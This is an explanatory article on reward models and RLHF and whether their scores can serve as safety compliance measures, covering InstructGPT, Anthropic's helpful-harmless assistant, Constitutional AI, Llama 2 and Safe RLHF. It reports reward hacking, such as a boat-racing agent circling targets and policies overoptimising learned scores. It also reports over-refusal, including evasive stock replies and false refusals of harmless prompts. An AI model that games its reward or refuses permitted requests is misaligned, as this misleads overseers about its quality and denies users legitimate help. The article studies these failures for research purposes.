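# Reward models and RLHF as measures of safety in language models

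## How a reward model scores answers

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on records of people choosing between answers, so a higher number means people are more likely to pick that answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that get higher numbers. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summaries. In 2022 OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that followed instructions, and the release of ChatGPT later that year made RLHF widely known.

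RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the later training into imitation of good examples, preference training (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can rarely check whether advice about medication was safe. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that checkable rewards leave out aims such as safety and tone. For those aims, developers still rely on scores learned from people's choices. They train models on the scores, use them to block answers, and sometimes cite them as evidence that a model is safe. To judge whether one score can show that a model complies with a safety standard, we first need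 to know how the score is produced.

### From comparisons to a number

Most accounts of RLHF start from the InstructGPT recipe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples on about 13,000 prompts. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person chose are called preference data. To make the reward model, the team took a copy of the imitation-trained model, removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and trained the network to output one number instead.

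The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, a and b for two answers, and r for the score:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the first answer scores 2.1 and the second 0.7. The difference is 1.4, e^1.4 is about 4, and so the formula puts the odds at four to one: people should prefer the first answer about 80% of the time. Training compares this prediction with what a person actually chose. If a is the chosen answer and b the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

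loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

and the developer adjusts the network's weights to bring the average loss down. In the example the loss is 0.22 if the person chose the first answer and 1.62 if the person chose the second, so a confident wrong prediction costs a good deal more than a confident right one.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted contractors' choices moderately well. They were right 72% of the time for contractors whose data they had learned from and 70% of the time for contractors they had not seen. This is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, about 73%. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Whatever a developer calls it, a score fitted to the training comparisons therefore mostly measures helpfulness.

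A single score per answer also cannot represent every pattern of choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can represent the choices only if the log odds around every such loop sum to zero. In practice, teams fit the formula without checking this condition. The same paper notes that a mere habit, such as favoring familiar formats or short answers, can satisfy the condition exactly, and the scores then reflect that habit too.

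### Training the policy on the score

The language model in training is called the policy. In the last step Ouyang and colleagues gave it about 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights a little so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm, PPO, works in small steps on purpose. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves performance on ordinary text, the quantity it raises is the average, over prompts x and sampled answers y, of

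r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the same answer had before this stage of training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point and is zero when it has not moved. The constant β controls how strongly this movement is penalised. Lambert describes this KL penalty as the most popular way of restraining the optimisation in 2026, as it was in 2022.

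Liu and colleagues write out the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers from before equal probability. With β at 1, the best policy produces the first answer four times as often as the second, matching the split among people. With β at 0.1, the ratio is e^14, or about 1.2 million to one. The policy then almost always produces the first answer, even though one person in five would prefer the second and lowering β adds no information about which is better.

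The penalty is also useful because a reward model's scores are extrapolations for answers outside the range it was trained on. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) notes that the KL term keeps the policy's output from straying far from that range.

### A scale without a zero

Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.1 and 10.7, but the difference is still 1.4, so the formula still predicts 80%. The loss is also unchanged, so the preference data can't determine whether the first answer should score 2.1 or 12.1. The added constant can differ between prompts, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero is arbitrary for each prompt and that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

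Developers can pin the scale down by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Zero then means "about as good as what a contractor wrote", averaged over prompts. It does not mean "safe". A clumsy paragraph about gardening could score −1, and a fluent answer to a harmful request could score +1 if the people who made the comparisons were rewarding helpfulness. (Developers have since built separate models for harm, called cost models, in which zero is meant to mark a boundary, but they had to add something to the plain comparisons to get it.)

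In practice, the level of a score carries some information about an answer's quality, even across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six public reward models, three trained on pairwise comparisons and three on ratings of single answers. They pooled four answers to each of 378 prompts and kept the top-scoring 30%, regardless of prompt. Human raters had given the kept answers an average helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random pick.

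Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then subtracted from each score the average score of some reference answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but it changed between 23% and 50% of the kept answers, depending on the reward model, and average helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In a separate experiment, they trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. The models without it ranked answers within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%, at the larger size) but picked a worse set across prompts. The usual benchmarks test ranking within a prompt, so they would have favoured the models that picked the worse set. These experiments measured helpfulness, and they don't show how far a level learned by accident would carry over to safety.

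Individual scores can also be erratic. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post by Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, printed the scores that a public reward model gave to a sentence as it grew word by word. "I love to walk" got −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" got 2.305, but adding a comma and then the word "what" lowered the score to −0.201. Fragments are an unfair test, since reward models learn from whole answers, and Lambert expected the large companies to have much better models. Still, a reader shown only the 2.305 could not tell what it meant.

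*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls for an additional calibration layer to convert scores into probabilities if a developer wants a probability of harm, and lists blocking unsafe output among the uses that need this layer. To train it, people have to label single answers as acceptable or not, rather than compare answers.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. The reward score is a proxy for people's judgement, and a developer who uses it as a safety score also treats that judgement as a proxy for safety. The score can therefore mislead if it doesn't match people's judgement or if that judgement is wrong about safety. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The modern form of Goodhart's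 law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces to Hoskin in 1996.

Reward hacking is when a system scores highly without doing what the score was meant to reward. The standard example is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this. RLHF uses human feedback on a large scale, but its score, which a network learns rather than a programmer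 writes, is still a proxy for the intended behavior.

Two papers define reward hacking precisely, in different ways. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from hopeless ones. They define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, and hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than that policy achieved. They prove that a penalty for leaving the starting policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the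 true reward, though the penalty has to be stronger when the correlation is weaker. They also argue for basing the penalty on the chi-squared divergence instead of the usual KL divergence, and report that this reduced hacking better in four settings, including RLHF.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is the more practical of the two because a developer could observe what it describes. Doing so requires measuring the true reward separately from the proxy, since a rising proxy score looks the same whether or not anything has gone wrong.

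A score that is accurate on average can still fail among the highest-scoring answers. The score can be treated as the goal plus an error, so picking the highest scores selects both good answers and answers with large errors in their favour. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the harm is slight. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse result. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related mechanism called "extremal Goodhart", in which hard optimisation leads outside the range of ordinary cases where the score and the goal were correlated. Both are reasons why, as Liu and colleagues stress, accuracy on held-out comparisons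 does not show that a reward model is reliable once a policy has trained on it. Training changes which answers the policy produces, and accuracy on the old answers is weak evidence of accuracy on the new ones.

### Best-of-n and the four uses of a score

A developer can also use the score without changing the language model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on a single query, often rely on techniques of this kind.

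A larger n makes the samples more likely to include an excellent answer. If one answer in twenty is excellent, the chance of getting at least one is 5% with a single sample, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. A larger n also makes the samples more likely to include an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. If the policy produces one such answer in a thousand, the chance of getting at least one is less than 2% with 16 samples but 63% with a thousand. Best-of-n returns that answer whenever the flaw lifts its score above the rest. Liu and colleagues give the same warning about large n.

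Developers use reward scores for training, choosing, blocking and reporting. In blocking, an answer has to clear a cut-off before a user sees it. In reporting, a developer quotes scores to describe how safe a model is. Chat services commonly block with a separate safety filter, which may be a classifier rather than a preference model. The boundary between choosing and reporting is blurred. For example, Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores on held-out prompts to decide which version of their imitation-trained model to keep. The four uses require very different properties of the reward scale.

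| Use | What the developer compares | Effect of adding 10 to every score for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Answers to the same prompt | None: the best policy is the same |
| Choosing | n answers to the same prompt | None: the same answer wins |
| Blocking | One answer with a fixed cut-off | Answers that failed may now pass |
| Reporting | A model's average with a cut-off, or with another model's average | The average rises; the gap between two models on the same prompts stays |

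Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect training, because every answer gains the same factor, e^(10/β), and the rescaling cancels it. RLHF was designed for training models and choosing between answers to the same prompt, and an arbitrary zero doesn't affect either use. But blocking answers requires a cut-off that means the same thing for every prompt, as does reporting that a model is safe rather than just safer than the last one.

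### Five tests for a compliance measure

A compliance measure is a measurement that a regulator, a customer or the developer accepts as showing that a model meets a stated safety requirement. This is the most demanding form of reporting, and a score must pass five tests to be used this way.

1. There is a stated rule. Somebody has written down what counts as a violation, and the score tracks that. "Contractors liked this answer better" is not a rule about safety. Writing one is harder than it sounds: Ouyang and colleagues began by asking contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, and gave up because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They asked about narrower things instead, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

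2. There is a fixed pass line. The developer sets it before looking at the results, and it means the same for every prompt and after every retraining of the reward model. A plain preference score fails here unless someone anchors it with labels of another kind.

3. The error rates at that line are known. There are two: how often an unsafe answer passes, and how often a harmless one fails. The second kind of error leads to over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. InstructGPT's 72% is neither of these figures, since it counts correctly ordered pairs, and a reward model can order two unsafe answers correctly and pass them both.

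4. The measure covers rare, severe failures. Averages bury them. If 999 answers score 3 and one disastrous answer scores −20, the average is 2.98. Sampling has limits as well: a thousand answers without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about three in a thousand. Several of the harms that Ouyang and colleagues asked about came up too seldom in their customers' prompts to show any statistically significant difference between models.

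5. The measure stays valid when developers optimise models against it. A thermometer reads the same whether or not anyone wants the room to be warm. A reward score may not, because training and best-of-n both seek out the answers on which it errs upwards. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are perhaps better treated as aids to training than as specifications to optimise, though they add that their definition is a conservative one and that a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimisation. A developer who wants to claim as much for a particular model has to check it with a second measurement, one that played no part in training the model or in choosing its answers.

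## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: one score for two aims

InstructGPT's reward score mostly measured helpfulness. In April 2022, a month after OpenAI described InstructGPT, a team at Anthropic, the company that later released the Claude models, tried to measure both helpfulness and harmlessness with one score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained one reward model on comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, then used RLHF to train a chat assistant on its scores. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still worth knowing because the team described its failures in detail and Anthropic released the comparisons, so other researchers could examine what went into the score.

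### Collecting the comparisons

Crowdworkers, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chatted with a language model. At each turn the interface showed two possible answers, the worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery. They picked the *more harmful* of the two answers, and the other counted as the better one.

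The team did not define either aim: "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit." They selected workers for the quality and variety of their writing, without checking their labels, and hoped that the diversity of the data would make up for the lack of checks. When Bai and colleagues later compared labels on about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

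| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A 52-billion-parameter language model without RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model with best-of-n, usually best of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF-trained models, updated roughly weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Helpfulness comparisons outnumber harmlessness comparisons by almost three to one. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons come from the earliest model, so the data contain very little evidence about which of two good replies to a harmful request is safer.

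### How well the score predicted people's choices

The team trained reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose slowly with model size and the amount of data. A formula fitted to the helpfulness data gives an accuracy of about 72% for a model of 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. The reward model trained on all the data agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. The later batches contain better answers, which are harder to tell apart.

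In two outside checks, the reward model's score picked up something about harm. Anthropic researchers had earlier written a set of comparisons to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the reward model got 86% of them right, against a reported average of 75% for people. On a public set of conversations in which other researchers had marked chatbot replies as harmful or harmless, the reward model gave the harmful replies significantly lower scores.

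The reward model was also confidently wrong on three of the hand-written comparisons. Each time it scored a polished answer containing misleading information above a plain admission of ignorance. The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. The reward model scored an answer that put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538) far above one that said "I don't know" and suggested trying Google. People wrote these answers, whereas the training data contained only answers from models. That may explain the mistakes, but a safety score shouldn't depend on who wrote the text.

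Bai and colleagues also tested calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, when it predicts an 80% chance that people will prefer an answer, they prefer it 80% of the time. Reward models trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated. Those trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the favoured answer a little more often than predicted. Calibration got worse at high scores, though, and RLHF pushes a policy's answers towards high scores.

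### Why the two aims pulled against each other

A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. The two aims often favour opposite answers to the same request. If somebody asks how to rob a bank, for example, a detailed plan is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless.

Training on a mixture of the two sets mostly solved this problem, especially in large models. When the team gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight, the smallest model lost 7.4% accuracy on helpfulness and the largest only 1.5%. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed reward model may in effect classify the request first and then score the answer by a different standard for each kind of request. If so, a high score indicates roughly that the answer is thorough when the request is for a recipe, and that it is a refusal when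 the request is for help making a bomb, so no single score level indicates safety for both.

The policy then learned to be evasive. Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. A policy can probably score very well on a red-teaming prompt with a reply like "I can't answer that", which only requires it to recognise that the request is harmful. Being helpful takes much more skill. Training therefore drove the policy's harmlessness scores to the top of the range in the comparison data while its helpfulness still had room to improve.

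The data collection made this worse because red-teamers always continued from the more harmful answer. Their conversations became more harmful as they went on, and after the first turn the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The team had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF, and they advised others to have workers pick the best answer instead of the worst. The resulting assistant was still much harder to provoke into harmful replies than one trained on helpfulness alone.

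A later audit supports this explanation. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations that the dataset records as the more harmless of a pair. In only 11.8% did the model refuse for safety reasons or explain what was wrong with the request. In 44.5% the reply was harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The auditors labelled the conversations themselves, so the exact shares depend on their judgement, but the first is far smaller than the other two. A reward model trained on these pairs is often trained to prefer failure to harm, and sometimes to prefer one harmful answer to another.

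### Checking one score with another

The KL penalty did little to keep the policy close to the initial model during RLHF. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 points off the reward. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. Because the penalty was so weak, it was important to check whether a rising score still meant better answers.

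To test this, they split the comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained the policy on scores from the first reward model and used the second only to check its answers. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave the policy a higher average score than the second did. This is an early example of the overoptimisation that OpenAI researchers measured systematically later that year. Larger reward models were less prone to it than smaller ones.

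The second score is a useful warning, but it is only partly independent of the first. Both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers' choices, so they could share a flaw, and the team warned that this made the experiment inconclusive. If both had learned to favour flat refusals, for instance, their scores would keep agreeing while the policy became more evasive.

Crowdworkers gave a more direct check by comparing versions of the policy from different points in training. The policy improved, but by significantly less than its scores predicted. Much of the gap arose because the live conversations differed from the prompts the team had used to measure the score. This limits the score's use as a safety measure, since real users also write their own prompts. The team studied average behaviour and left the worst case for later work.

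### InstructGPT's order of priorities

OpenAI had avoided the conflict by putting helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training comparisons. It put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that these two were "what we really care about", but that any other order in training would have required "difficult design decisions", which they left to future work.

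Anthropic's score included harmlessness, but nobody specified how much harm a given amount of help could justify. The balance between the two depended on the number of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and on the mix of prompts during RLHF, which the team adjusted when the policy became too evasive.

The two companies also chose their labellers differently. OpenAI screened its contractors with a test that included spotting harmful outputs, and gave them detailed written instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets Anthropic's choice as treating crowdworkers' judgements as evidence about what is helpful or harmless, rather than having workers extend the designers' own judgement. That is a reasonable way to study a training method, which was the team's stated goal, but it doesn't produce a rule for checking answers.

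### Written principles instead of human harm labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) concluded that Anthropic's assistant had become evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. To address this, Anthropic kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced the human labels for harm with labels from a language model that followed written principles.

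The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It answers a red-teaming prompt, then repeatedly criticises its answer according to a principle and rewrites it. The developers train a fresh model on the rewritten answers, and this second model produces pairs of answers to harmful prompts. Another language model judges which answer in each pair is less harmful, using one of 16 principles picked at random, and its probabilities for the two answers become the label. The team mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, trained a single reward model on the mixture and ran RLHF as before. The reward model still gave one score for both aims, but the harm labels were now based on a short list of written principles that anyone could read.

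Bai and colleagues found the new assistant "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers judged it significantly more harmless than the assistant trained on human harm labels. Part of that advantage comes from a change in the test. In the December study, the team told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older assistant had learned from comparisons collected without that instruction, so it lost points for behaviour that its training had rewarded. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of AI labels from the effect of the new instruction, which might also have made an assistant trained on human labels less evasive.

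Too much training on the new score made policies overly harsh with some users, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-teaming prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. The principles were provisional, and some were very general. Under one of them, the model had to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A model can use that principle to rank two answers, but the principle doesn't define what counts as a violation.

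### What a reward model learned from the dataset

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied what a reward model learns from the released comparisons. It used two small public models from the OpenAssistant project, with 435 million parameters each. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on the same three plus Anthropic's. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer for 19 features, including whether it was helpful and whether it was harmless. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to the score, holding the prompt and the other features constant.

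Before the reward model was trained on Anthropic's comparison data, being harmless lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points. After training, it raised the score by 2.09 points, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2, while the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The training had changed the model's scoring roughly as Anthropic intended.

Even so, in 26% of the pairs it was trained on, the retrained model gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. The abstract of *SEAL* reports this figure for parts of the dataset where the AI labeller disagreed with people, but the calculation in the body covers all 160,800 pairs. The reward model was wrong both before and after training on the dataset in 18% of pairs, and went from right to wrong in another 8%.

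Some of them may be errors in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice 86% of the time where the reward model had been right both times, but only 34% of the time where the reward model had been wrong both times. Its labels also showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, though the labels were yes or no, so two answers that were harmful to different degrees would count as equal. The 26% is therefore how often the reward model disagreed with crowdworkers, not the share of unsafe answers it would let through.

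Tone also affected the results. When Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style with the same meaning, agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Making the preferred answer sound less positive raised the odds of a new error by 13%. The effect is small, but tone shouldn't affect a safety score at all.

### Use of the dataset since then

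By 2024, Chehbouni and colleagues had counted more than 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it. Researchers were still using it in 2026, although they had become more careful with its labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an automatic method to flag 450 suspicious pairs among the 8,552 in the test set, and the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of their labels wrong. With two other AI models also acting as judges, at least two of the three agreed on an error in 118 pairs, and all three agreed in only 38.

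*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training an open language model with RLHF on the dataset's prompts but not its labels. All the scores came from a newer public reward model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) still uses the dataset to study conflicting aims, but gives each aim its own reward. The user sets the balance in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and training combines the rewards in those proportions. The policy still learns from one number, but the weight on harmlessness is now explicit.

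## Llama 2 and Safe RLHF: a safety score with a pass line

Anthropic's 2022 reward models combined helpfulness and harmlessness in one number, and no value of that number meant that an answer was safe. In 2023, Meta, for its Llama 2 language models, and researchers at Peking University, in a method called Safe RLHF, each gave safety its own score, with a pass line separating safe answers from unsafe ones. Both teams had people label single answers as safe or unsafe as well as compare pairs, because comparisons alone can't determine where the pass line belongs.

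### Llama 2's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's annotators wrote prompts, chose the better of two answers to each and graded how much better it was. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way. For the safety comparisons, annotators tried to provoke bad answers, followed written guidelines on risks such as crime, hatred and unqualified medical advice, and marked which answers were safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, only the preferred answer was safe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer.

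Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety so that neither had to classify the prompt first. Bai and colleagues suspected that their mixed reward model was doing this. Meta trained the safety model on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, plus 10% helpfulness data, which improved accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe. The safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of held-out safety pairs. Its accuracy was 94.3% where annotators thought one answer was significantly better and 55.3%, close to guessing, where they saw almost no difference. The helpfulness model did nearly as well on the same safety pairs, at 62.8%.

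During reinforcement learning, Meta combined the two scores with a simple rule. Write S for the safety score and H for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1:

reward(x, y) = S(x, y) if Meta had flagged prompt x as risky, or if S(x, y) < 0.15

reward(x, y) = H(x, y) otherwise

Meta used an answer's safety score as its reward if the prompt was flagged or the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.05 therefore received a reward of 0.05. Meta then rescaled the reward and subtracted a KL penalty, much as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

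### What a cut-off of 0.15 lets through

Meta reported a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for this cut-off on its safety test set. Precision is the share of answers below the cut-off that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe answers that fall below it. At a recall of 0.55, the cut-off catches 55 of every 100 unsafe answers and lets the other 45 pass.

The precision is harder to apply to our 1,000 answers, because it depends on how common unsafe answers are. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, a precision of 0.89 means the cut-off wrongly caught about 5% of the safe answers. At that rate, it would catch about 48 safe answers in our example along with the 55 unsafe ones, and the precision would be only 53%. The other 45 unsafe answers would pass, so the cut-off would reduce the unsafe share from 10% of all answers to 5%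 of those that passed.

Meta used the cut-off to choose the training reward, not to block answers to users. An unsafe answer that the cut-off misses is rewarded according to its helpfulness score, so training can make such answers more common. The recall of 0.55 was measured on the test set, before any such effect.

Meta also used safety scores to report results. In one experiment, it trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus a different share of about 100,000 safety examples for each version, from none to all. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the lowest scores gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Examining the lowest scores is better than quoting only an average.

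But neither score showed that the model was also refusing more harmless requests. Meta's researchers noticed this by talking to the model, then trained a separate classifier to count refusals. Even with all the safety data, false refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Refusing to give the recipe is safe, so it should not lower a safety score.

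Meta was aware of Goodhart's law and checked its scores in several ways. It compared them with those of a more general reward model trained on public datasets and saw no divergence. Llama 2 beat ChatGPT more often when Meta's own reward models were the judges than when GPT-4 was, though GPT-4 still preferred the latest version of Llama 2 over 60% of the time. Human raters also evaluated the major versions. Meta suspected that regularly updating the reward models with fresh comparisons of the newest model's answers had helped to prevent divergence. But a retrained reward model can have a different scale, so a developer who wants a fixed pass line has to measure the error rates at 0.15 again after each update.

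### BeaverTails: labels for single answers

The Peking University researchers published their data in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They took provocative questions, mostly from conversations in which Anthropic's workers had tried to elicit harmful replies, and generated answers with Alpaca-7B, a small language model from Stanford. More than 70 crowdworkers first judged each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse and terrorism, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

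Because the question and answer are judged together, a good reply to a dangerous question counts as safe, while detailed instructions for making methamphetamine can rank high for helpfulness and still count as extremely harmful. The larger of the two releases contains 333,963 safety labels, covering 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings.

Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 81.68% of safety labels but only 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement on either. The low agreement on comparisons is surprising because workers had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, which made some comparisons easy. People seem to apply a written pass line more consistently than they rank answers by degree of harm, which is encouraging for a compliance measure. However, the label is coarse. A mild insult and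 a bomb recipe both count as unsafe, whereas OpenAI's later rule-based rewards check separate rules.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used the same two-stage annotation to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a separate cost model C for harm. A higher cost means a more harmful answer. In each pair, let w be the answer that people ranked as more harmful and l the other one. Let s be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The loss for the pair is

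loss = −log σ( C(w) − C(l) ) − log σ( s(w) · C(w) ) − log σ( s(l) · C(l) )

The first term is the usual loss for a comparison. To derive the other two, Dai and colleagues imagined an answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a real answer y is more harmful than this boundary answer is σ(C(y) − 0), or σ(C(y)). Nobody has to write the boundary answer, because the safety labels supply the results of its comparisons. A "harmful" label counts as a win for y, and a "harmless" label counts as a loss, which has probability σ(−C(y)). The sign s lets σ(s·C(y)) cover both cases.

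With the two extra terms, adding a constant to every cost changes the loss. If a harmful answer has cost 1 and a harmless one has cost −2, the loss is 0.05 for the comparison plus 0.31 and 0.13 for the labels, or 0.49 in total. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.05 but raises the total loss to 8.05, because the harmless answer now has cost 8.

With the label terms alone, a cost of zero means the model predicts a 50% chance that a crowdworker would call the answer harmful. A developer who wanted only a 5% chance of a harmful label would need a cost of about −2.9. That figure assumes that σ(C) is a calibrated probability, and the comparison term can distort that calibration.

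Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that a cost of zero is a less reliable boundary between safe and unsafe answers than it looks. A prompt with k answers has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons might outweigh the labels. In their example, people consistently rank one harmless answer as more harmful than another harmless answer whose cost is −0.9. They calculate that with about five answers, the one ranked more harmful gets a cost of +0.1, which classifies it as unsafe.

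This calculation counts each label once per answer, but the Safe RLHF loss includes both labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. With the published loss, the best cost in the example is half of −0.9, or −0.45, regardless of the number of comparisons. The counter-example therefore fails, though a network that scores many thousands of answers with one set of weights can still give some of them a cost with the wrong sign.

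### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues started from the constraint that a safety standard would ideally impose:

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y from the policy

They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, which sees only a sample of the answers that a policy can produce. They replaced it with a constraint on the average:

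maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to (average of C(x, y)) + d ≤ 0

The constant d is a safety margin that the developer sets, and a larger d is stricter. To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as a price on harm. The policy learns to raise

average R − λ · ( average C + d )

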